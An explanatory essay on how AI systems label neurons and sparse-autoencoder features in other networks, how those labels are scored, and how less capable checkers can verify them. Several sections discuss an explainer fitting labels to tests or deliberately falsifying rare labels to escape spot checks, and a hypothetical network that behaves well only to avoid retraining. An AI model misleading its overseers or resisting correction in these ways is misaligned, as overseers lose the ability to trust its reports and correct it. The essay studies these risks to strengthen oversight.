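# Checking an AI's explanations of a neural network when the AI is more capable than its checkers

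## How AI systems interpret other networks, and what it means to check them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical settings (the weights), rather than writing the program line by line, and they mostly do not know why the resulting network works. People used to investigate this themselves. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023 by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, describes using the company's model GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then to grade those explanations. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect, but researchers continued to divide the work this way, with one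 AI system explaining a piece of a network, another scoring the explanation, and people reading the scores.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a neuron is the smallest part that produces one of these numbers. When the number rises above zero, researchers say the neuron fires. Researchers have more access to these neurons than any brain scientist has to those in a brain. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and rerun the network on any input, as Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*.

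The recordings don't show what a neuron's activity means. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older image classifier, a single neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One suspected cause of this mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. This works fairly well because only a few concepts are present in any one text.

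Even without that crowding, training can favor a neuron that responds to more than one situation. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average error (cross-entropy, the usual penalty in training) is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

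Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the f's. The second penalty pushes most f's to zero on any given input. Each direction d is called a feature, and it fires when its f is above zero. Ideally, a feature fires on only one kind of thing.

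In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature fires on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, it fires on mentions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English.

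The dictionary doesn't capture everything in Claude's activations, though. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation, which leaves up to 35% outside any feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for GPT-4. When researchers replaced the real activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. So even if every one of those features were labeled correctly, much of GPT-4 would remain undescribed.

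### Labelling a feature by machine

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the labelling pipeline step by step in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the subject model (the network under study) over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. One feature fired in snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and in a sentence about the term "regression".

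An explainer, which in the main set-up was Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, then looked for the pattern in 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and the strength of each firing noted. It labelled the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". A scorer, also a language model, then received the label and a mixed set of snippets, and had to pick out those on which the feature fires. The better it sorts them, the higher the label's grade. The scorer has no access to the subject model, so any accuracy above chance should come from the label. Researchers run and grade this test in several ways, each with its own formula and blind spots.

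Machines write the labels because there are too many features for people to label. At one minute a feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to label the 34-million-feature dictionary. About 65% of those features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but skipping them still leaves nearly a century of work. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels for a million features at $200. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind that pipeline, put the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. The group also found machine labels about as good as human ones, although the human labels came from one researcher and covered 35 features.

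### What a checker needs

People depend on the explainer to label single features because there is too much to read. Checkers, the people who must decide whether to believe a label, can still pick a feature at random, read its snippets and label it again themselves. They lose that option once the explainer can find things they could not find at all.

There are early signs that AI systems can interpret other networks. On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators posted *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the raw weights of other networks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Astra worked out from the weights alone that one network had learned to play the video game Pong. The Russian technology site iXBT describes a repair in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("Like gene editing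 for neural networks"). Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, kept repeating itself, and 93% of its answers on a mathematics test reached the length limit. Astra traced the looping to a direction in two of the model's layers and changed 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights. The test score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Anyone can check that repair by running the test before and after it, even without knowing how to find the fault. Checkers need tests like this, which take little effort, are much easier than the original work, and don't rely on the explainer's word. However, the score shows only that the edit helps. It only partly supports Astra's explanation of why, since a different explanation of the same weights might predict the same improvement.

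The episode also does not show that Astra's abilities are beyond human reach yet. The target models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra probably learned the skill from training on earlier experiments led by people. Astra found no comparable fix for a second small model, which rarely looped. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a model small enough to run on his own computer could manage one of the post's reading examples.

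### Four levels of claim

How far such tests can reach depends on what the explainer claims. It is useful to sort interpretations into four levels.

Level 1 is a claim about when a feature fires. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". To check that label, a person or a scorer predicts the firings on new texts and compares the predictions with the recorded values. Running the subject model gives the true value for any text with very little compute, but somebody still has to decide which texts count. Templeton and colleagues show that the strongest firings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature nearly all concern the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist sights. A critical post on LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's firings have nothing to do with the bridge,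 so a name taken from the top examples gives false security. Both descriptions can be true, because the strongest firings are only some of the total.

Level 2 is a claim about what a feature causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts on which it fires follow no simple pattern. To check a level 2 label, an experimenter turns the feature up, lets the model write, and sees whether the label fits what changed. A correct level 1 label does not show that a level 2 label is correct, so *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the two claims separately, the first by observation and the second by intervention. The right answer is also less clear-cut than at level 1, because someone must choose how far to turn the feature up and must judge the resulting text.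 Turning it up far enough makes the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, so that almost any feature looks easy to explain.

A level 3 claim describes how parts of a network combine in a computation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). It used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Researchers can check such a claim by disabling everything outside the named parts and seeing whether the behaviour survives, or by replacing those parts with a version built by hand. Results for larger models have been poor. A set of parts that reproduces a network's average performance on a task can be a bad guide to its behaviour on any single example, and the result of the check depends on exactly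 how researchers disable the rest. Researchers have also tended to pick tasks that are simple to define, so their successes are weak evidence that these methods would work on an arbitrary piece of reasoning.

Level 4 is a claim about what the network wants, though what it would mean for a network to want anything is disputed. Suppose an explainer examines millions of features and reports that a network wants to keep its present goals and behaves well only to avoid being retrained by its developers. Finding a feature for deception would not confirm the report. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. A network needs some representation of deceit to summarise a spy novel. Sharkey and colleagues expect that it may be hard to distinguish features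 that recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it, but add that a detector that responds to both would still be of some use.

The network's behaviour does not easily settle whether the report is correct, either. A more innocent explanation is that the network behaves well because it values behaving well, and in ordinary situations both explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when the network has reason to think that nobody can retrain it, but a checker who stages such a situation must keep the network from noticing that it is staged. Unlike at level 1, no recorded number gives the right answer. Researchers know the answer only if they planted the goal themselves, and even then it is hard to know whether a natural goal would look the same.

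### Plausibility and faithfulness

When few tests are available, people judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an interpretation is to humans. They distinguish it from "faithfulness", which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

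They also show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. In their example, a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and they will make better decisions. But the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answers, so better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

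Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a convincing argument against asking people to read an explanation and rate it, but less so against asking them to use the explanation to predict something and then look up the answer. A checker less capable than the explainer has to rely on tests of this second kind, which the same paper also describes.

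The two authors add that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", because every interpretation simplifies and so must fail on some inputs. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. There is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from November 2026, still uses the same two definitions. It describes faithfulness as an open problem because the available proxy measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

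### Three ways an explainer can mislead

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful because of an honest error, because it was fitted to the test, or because the AI intended to mislead. A check that exposes one of these causes may miss another.

An honest explanation can still be wrong if it is based on a misleading sample. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Each interpretation was reasonable given the examples. The natural remedy is to test an explanation on new texts from a different source.

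Fitting the test is harder to notice because the score looks good. Suppose the "stop" feature from before gets the overly broad label "fires on the word stop". EleutherAI points out that a scorer using this label could mark every "stop" and still do well on the oldest of the tests, which rewards finding the firings more than it punishes false alarms. An explainer that researchers train or select for high scores will drift towards such labels, even with no plan to deceive anyone. More texts of the same kind will not expose the problem, but a different test might, such as one full of sentences where "stop" appears and the feature does not fire.

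Intent would mean that the explainer has a better account available but gives a worse one to change what the checker believes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and lists persuasion among the purposes for which people explain things. The nearest technical precedent in Sharkey and colleagues' review is work in which researchers deliberately built networks that produce misleading pictures of their own features. Because the intent was the researchers' own, this work shows that someone can rig such pictures but doesn't show that an explainer would.

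Spot checks that catch careless errors can also miss deliberate ones. If an explainer carelessly gets one label in ten wrong, a checker who redoes 1,000 labels at random will find about a hundred mistakes. But if it deliberately falsifies a single label out of 34 million, a sample of that size has only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of including it.

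## Scores that test whether an explanation predicts activations

Researchers test level 1 claims with several scores, all based on having a scorer predict a feature's firings from its label. The scores differ in exactly what the scorer predicts and which texts it is given.

### Simulation scoring

The oldest of these scores is simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced in a 2023 paper. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights.

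The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 64-token passages from a large collection of internet text and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received a few of the passages on which it fired most strongly, with the activations listed, and wrote a short explanation. A separate run of GPT-4 then received the explanation and some passages without their activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction was the average of the values on the scale, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigned to each, so an even split between 0 and 5 counted as 2.5.

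The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s, taken over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

The bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron's activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 0) on one five-token text and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) on another. From the label, the scorer predicts (0, 2, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 0). It underestimates the one real activation and predicts small activations at two tokens where the neuron is inactive. Over the ten tokens, the true activations average 0.8 and the predictions average 1. The formula's numerator is 8 × 6 − 10 × 0.8 × 1 = 40, and the two sums of squares in its denominator are 57.6 and 34. The score is therefore 40 / √(57.6 ×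 34), or about 0.90.

Halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.90, because correlation ignores scale. A label can therefore score well without indicating how strongly the neuron fires in absolute terms. The second text would have no score on its own, because correlation is undefined when the neuron never fires, so the choice of texts matters a lot for neurons and features that fire rarely.

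### Which texts go into the test

Testing a label on a random sample of text often fails because the feature may never fire in the sample, which then can't show whether the label is right. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the mentions were spread evenly, ten random passages of 64 tokens would have about a 94% chance of containing none.

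OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, for which the scorer sees some of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, mixed with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give a second reason for this choice in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the paper. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no short description of everything they do. With top-and-random scores, researchers can still ask whether the method would work if that problem were solved.

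*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most evaluations use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. This measures recall, the share of the neuron's firings that a label covers, but not precision, the share of texts matching the label on which the neuron fires. Random passages are supposed to test precision, but they seldom contain anything close enough to the label to do so.

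The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how much the choice of test texts can affect a score. Suppose the scorer has the label "fires on the word stop" and predicts 8 on each "stop". The first text is the one from the worked example, and its third token is a "stop" after "don't". If the second text contains no "stop", the predictions match the activations exactly and this overly broad label scores 1. If the second text contains one "stop" on which the feature does not fire, the same label scores 0.67.

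### How GPT-2's neurons scored

GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions can account for. That share is 64% at a score of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.15.

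OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", while GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly. Scores were also lower in deeper layers and fell steeply with larger subject models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on a frontier system.

A low score can have several causes, and one of OpenAI's experiments helps to separate them. The researchers looked for directions in GPT-2's activations, each a weighted combination of neurons, that would be easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated values fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an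 average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that GPT-4 could write explanations that predicted activations, and that much of the reason for the low scores was that the neurons were hard to explain. The figures may overstate the gain, because the procedure chooses directions for their scores.

More recent work on neurons suggests the same. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents split each neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and write a label for each. Neurons had two to six meanings on average, depending on the model and layer. After the labels were rewritten over several rounds with the score as feedback, the average correlations on three open models were between 0.39 and 0.66. The rewriting added 0.05 to 0.10. These correlations are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15, because *NeuronScope* grades each label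 only against the part of the neuron's behaviour that it is meant to cover.

OpenAI had also found that revising explanations helped. It asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran GPT-2 on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the resulting activations. This differs from revising an explanation just to raise its score, because the new texts can expose mistakes that don't show up in the original sample.

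An explanation might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations in ways a human reader couldn't follow, so OpenAI tested whether people also prefer the explanations that score well. It found that they do, which makes it unlikely that these explanations are gibberish. But people who prefer an explanation are judging how plausible it is, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against using such judgements to measure faithfulness.

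### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is demanding because the scorer must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a predictor that identified only when it fires, and guessed its average strength each time, would capture most of the variation. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't.

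In detection, the scorer gets a label and five short texts in shuffled order. It marks each text 1 if it predicts that the feature fires anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't have to identify which word activates the feature. For a label about the tight end position in American football, a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1 and a snippet about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0.

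Fuzzing tests whether an explanation helps a scorer tell which tokens a feature fires on. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In its 2024 version of the test, EleutherAI divided each feature's firings into ten bands by strength and drew seven texts from each band. Five of the seven kept their correct marks. In the other two, the researchers marked random tokens on which the feature had not fired.

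A scorer that approves all seventy texts is right 71% of the time. EleutherAI corrects for this with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the correctly marked and wrongly marked texts. That scorer then gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't in their later tests. The median label for a large dictionary of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

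The same label can score very differently on the two tests. One Gemma feature fires on phrases like "is needed" and on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information ...". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that the marked words were linking verbs. On detection it scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Linking verbs occur in most English sentences, so the scorer could not tell from the label which texts activated the feature. A label that describes the token but not its context can pass fuzzing, especially when the token is common.

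Detection has the opposite weakness, because it gives full credit to a label that picks out the right sort of passage even if the label is wrong about which word matters. It also needs good negative examples. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, and random negative examples are so varied that the token a feature fires on may not appear in any of them. Detection then cannot show whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in one context.

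Fuzzing should in principle be the stricter of the two on precision, but EleutherAI reports that in its own tests the scorer mostly failed to notice the wrong marks, even though they were placed at random. The group suspected that the task was too hard for the model. It later got higher scores with a revised set-up, but a scorer may still pass a test by agreeing too readily.

### Surprisal, embedding and generation

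Surprisal scoring tests whether a feature's label helps a language model predict the texts on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues measure how probable the model finds each text after reading the real label, and again after reading the filler label "Various unrelated sentences". If the real label is informative, replacing the filler with it should raise the probability more for texts on which the feature fires than for other texts. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen text on which the feature fires shows a larger increase than a randomly chosen one on which it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

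Embedding scoring requires no reasoning about the label. A small model of 400 million weights turns the label and each text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The label scores well if its list is closer to those of texts that activate the feature than to those of other texts. This measures little more than shared subject matter. One feature fires on "plus" in sentences like "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation". Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the sentence uses a conjunction but its subject is the price of a unit.

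A label can also score well on embedding or fuzzing but poorly on simulation. A label about words that "connect clauses or indicate direction, movement, or progression" scored 0.74 on embedding, where it was enough that most of the texts mentioned motion, but 0.04 on simulation, where the scorer kept choosing the wrong words. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer can easily tell a marked link from a marked non-link, but the label does not specify which part of the link the feature fires on.

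Across 800 labels, the scores fall into two loose groups. Fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right tokens, and their rank correlation is 0.75. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend on recognising the right passages, and their rank correlations with one another range from 0.62 to 0.79. The rank correlation between simulation and surprisal is only 0.15. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score, and detection and fuzzing, which take little compute, make a sensible pair because a label must get both the context and the token right to score well on both.

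EleutherAI also tried generation scoring, which doesn't depend on existing text. A model reads the label and writes ten new texts that should make the feature fire, and the researchers run the subject model on them. This tests precision, because a label that omits an essential condition will lead the writing model to produce texts that don't activate the feature. A significant share of labels produced such texts, but EleutherAI could not tell how much of the failure was due to the labels and how much to the writing model. Generation scoring can also miss problems with recall. A model given the label "fires on stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop", and the label would pass without being tested on "won't stop" or a plain "stop".

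### Cost, and agreement with people

Price has decided much of which score people use. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 texts each, and separately compared each score with human ratings:

| Score | What the scorer has to do | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 | 0.60 |
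| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are right | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether the feature fires in a text | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Assign a probability to each text | not given | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compare label and text for similarity | about $50, with a small embedding model | | 0.32 |

Simulation has two prices because researchers can run it in two ways. The cheaper way processes a whole text in a single pass, but it requires the probabilities that the scorer gives to tokens in its own prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. The more expensive way sends a separate request for every token. At those prices, fuzzing every label in a dictionary of 34 million features with Llama would cost about $230,000, and simulating them token by token with Claude would cost about $74 million.

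Human raters saw a label next to a text and chose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 texts, with at least five texts per label. A rank correlation compares how two measures order the labels, so fuzzing's 0.69 means that labels people rated highly also tended to rank high on fuzzing.

Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be luck, because with 81 labels each of these figures has a margin of error of more than 0.1 in either direction. Its lead over the two lowest scores is less likely to be due to chance. It is also unclear how far human ratings should be the standard. The raters compared each label with particular texts, which is better than judging whether it sounds right, but they saw far fewer texts per feature than the automatic scorers did. For features that people find hard to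 recognise, disagreement with human raters could even count in a score's favour.

### Labels from the strongest examples

An explainer given only a feature's strongest activations tends to write a narrow label. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer used the strongest examples to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When given examples from the feature's whole range of activations, it wrote a label that also covered zones, cushions, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. The feature seems to respond partly to the letters and partly to the idea, which the strongest examples didn't show. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

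Narrow labels are better at rejecting texts that don't activate the feature, but they miss weaker activations. Their accuracy falls steadily from the strongest band of activations to the weakest. Labels from a wide sample also lose accuracy on weak activations, but less.

A wide sample can also make the pattern harder to find. For a second feature, the explainer used the top examples to produce a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. With examples from the whole range, it produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than a random label. On average, labels from wide samples scored higher, though by less than the buffer example suggests. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 with examples spread evenly over the bands of strength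 and 0.73 with top examples. On embedding, labels from top examples scored slightly higher.

OpenAI had come to the opposite conclusion about how to choose examples. In its experiments, showing GPT-4 weaker activations lowered the scores, and showing it more than the top five passages made little difference. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's scoring relied largely on top-activating passages, which favored labels written from a neuron's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues took equal numbers of test texts from each band of activation strength, so narrow labels scored lower. Neurons and SAE features also differ, and no one seems to have run both tests on the same units to measure how much each factor contributes.

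The best way to write a label therefore depends on the claim it should support. The top examples may be the right evidence for what a feature stands for at its clearest. But if someone wants to use the feature to detect some content whenever it appears, weak firings matter a great deal, and a label that leaves them out will mislead them about how often the feature fires.

### Stronger explainers and stronger scorers

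In 2023 OpenAI found that more capable explainers got higher average scores, but that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human-written ones. Paulo and colleagues found that scores levelled off as explainers became more capable. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the larger 70B version and 0.75 for the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A human's labels for 100 features also scored 0.75. Showing the explainer 60 examples instead of 40 didn't help either.

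This plateau may mean that the labels were about as good as short labels for these features can be, or that the tests were too easy to reward a better label. Once a label is good enough to sort random texts, making it more precise doesn't raise its score. The simulation scores slightly favour the second reading. On that harder task, the human's labels had a median score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for the larger Llama's. Paulo and colleagues caution that they had not tuned their instructions for Claude. If the tests were too easy, these scores would be little help in telling whether an explainer far better than people was using its ability to write better labels.

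A label's score depends partly on the scoring model. Given identical labels, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median of 0.70 on fuzzing and 0.26 on simulation, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.76 and 0.29, and Claude reached 0.76 and 0.33. Beyond a certain point, the scorer's size matters less for detection and fuzzing than for simulation. Comparing two labels is therefore fair only if the same model scored both.

This dependence matters when the explainer is more capable than the checker. OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. An accurate label for such a neuron might score badly because a weak scorer couldn't apply it. Replacing the scorer with a stronger model would raise the score, but then the checker would know only that a powerful model could use the label. Giving people the same task would test whether they could also use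 it to predict activations.

### How much a high score can establish

At most, a high score shows that a particular scorer can use the label to predict when the feature fires on the sampled text. That is useful evidence for a level 1 claim, and the checker can get it without trusting the explainer. According to Zhang and Wang, the score depends on how finely one divides up concepts, which texts one samples, and which models do the explaining and judging. OpenAI similarly warned that even its high-scoring explanations could fail badly on texts unlike those in the sample, because they described correlations between text and firing without explaining the mechanism behind them.

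Interpreting an average score over a whole dictionary requires even more care, because the average usually weights every feature equally. Zhang and Wang looked at hundreds of SAEs, whose dictionaries have thousands of features, and found that the ten features that fire most often typically supply 7.8% of all the activation on an input. In some SAEs they supply over 30%. The features with the largest shares also tend to be harder to interpret. A dictionary can therefore have a good average score even if its labels are worst for the features that contribute the most activation.

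A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong, the scorer may be too weak, or the feature may have no short description in terms of the texts that activate it. The "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, although its effect on the model's output is easy to describe once researchers intervene on it.

A perfect score doesn't show what a feature is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on every full stop. The label "fires on full stops" could predict its activations without error, but the neuron might be causing later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might be counting sentences.

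## Scores that test an explanation by changing the network

A neuron that fires on every full stop encodes the presence of a full stop, in the sense that someone could read it off the activations, but the rest of the network might not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations (an intervention) and see what happens to the output.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

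OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 included an early check of this kind, called ablation scoring. (To ablate a part of a network is to remove its contribution and see what the network loses.) The scorer reads a label and predicts the neuron's activations, as in simulation scoring. The researchers then run GPT-2 with the predictions in place of the real activations and compare its next-token probabilities with those from an unaltered run. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

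score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the altered and unaltered probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. D(average) is the same measure when the researchers hold the neuron at its average activation on every token, so that it carries no information about the text. If holding the neuron at its average gives a difference of 0.010 and using the simulated activations gives 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations work as well in the network as the real ones, and 0 means that they work no better than a constant.

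Ablation scoring and correlation count different errors. A wrong prediction does not lower the ablation score if the rest of the network ignores the neuron at that point. Ablation scoring also requires predictions of the right size, which correlation does not. But it still tests a level 1 claim. The label "fires on full stops" could score 1, because it would let the scorer reproduce the activations, and the network would then behave as usual. The score would not show what the network does with those activations. Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

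### OpenAI's best labels under two tests

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, describes two harder tests of OpenAI's labels. In the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the words that activated it fitted the label.

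On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the firings. One neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003". Another, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The labels carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But within this group, labels that scored higher on OpenAI's test did no better on the new one (the correlation was −0.1).

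Huang and colleagues give an example of a label that can pass one test and fail the other. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label predicts is wrong. OpenAI's test used five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. A test that samples words from the label will expose it almost at once.

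For the intervention test, the researchers copied a neuron's activation from one run of the network into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron encodes the year, copying its activation from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Other tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. The researchers wanted tasks that the model solves perfectly, so that they could attribute a wrong answer to the copied activation.

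They found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer in the predicted way, so they changed neurons in groups. For a concept such as numbers or locations, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, swapped the top few percent, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. Except on numbers, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random.

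Neurons may be the wrong unit to label, but that can't be the whole reason for the failure. When the researchers ranked the same neurons by how selectively they fired on the relevant words, the swaps worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The labels had therefore lost information in the activations about which neurons mattered. But the result does not show that any particular label is false, because no single neuron had the predicted effect, whatever its label. A neuron might also matter for a task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons labelled "numerical values" might do different jobs, one detecting a number in an early layer and the other comparing two numbers in a later layer.

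### Scoring what a feature does to the text

An SAE feature is a direction spread over many neurons, so changing one feature can have a visible effect where changing one neuron does not. Paulo and colleagues built a score for level 2 claims on this basis, which they call intervention scoring. It is the average, over many prompts, of

log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | unaltered text)

Here z is the label, and p is the probability the scorer gives it after reading a text. The subject model wrote the altered text with the feature turned up and the unaltered text without any change to the network.

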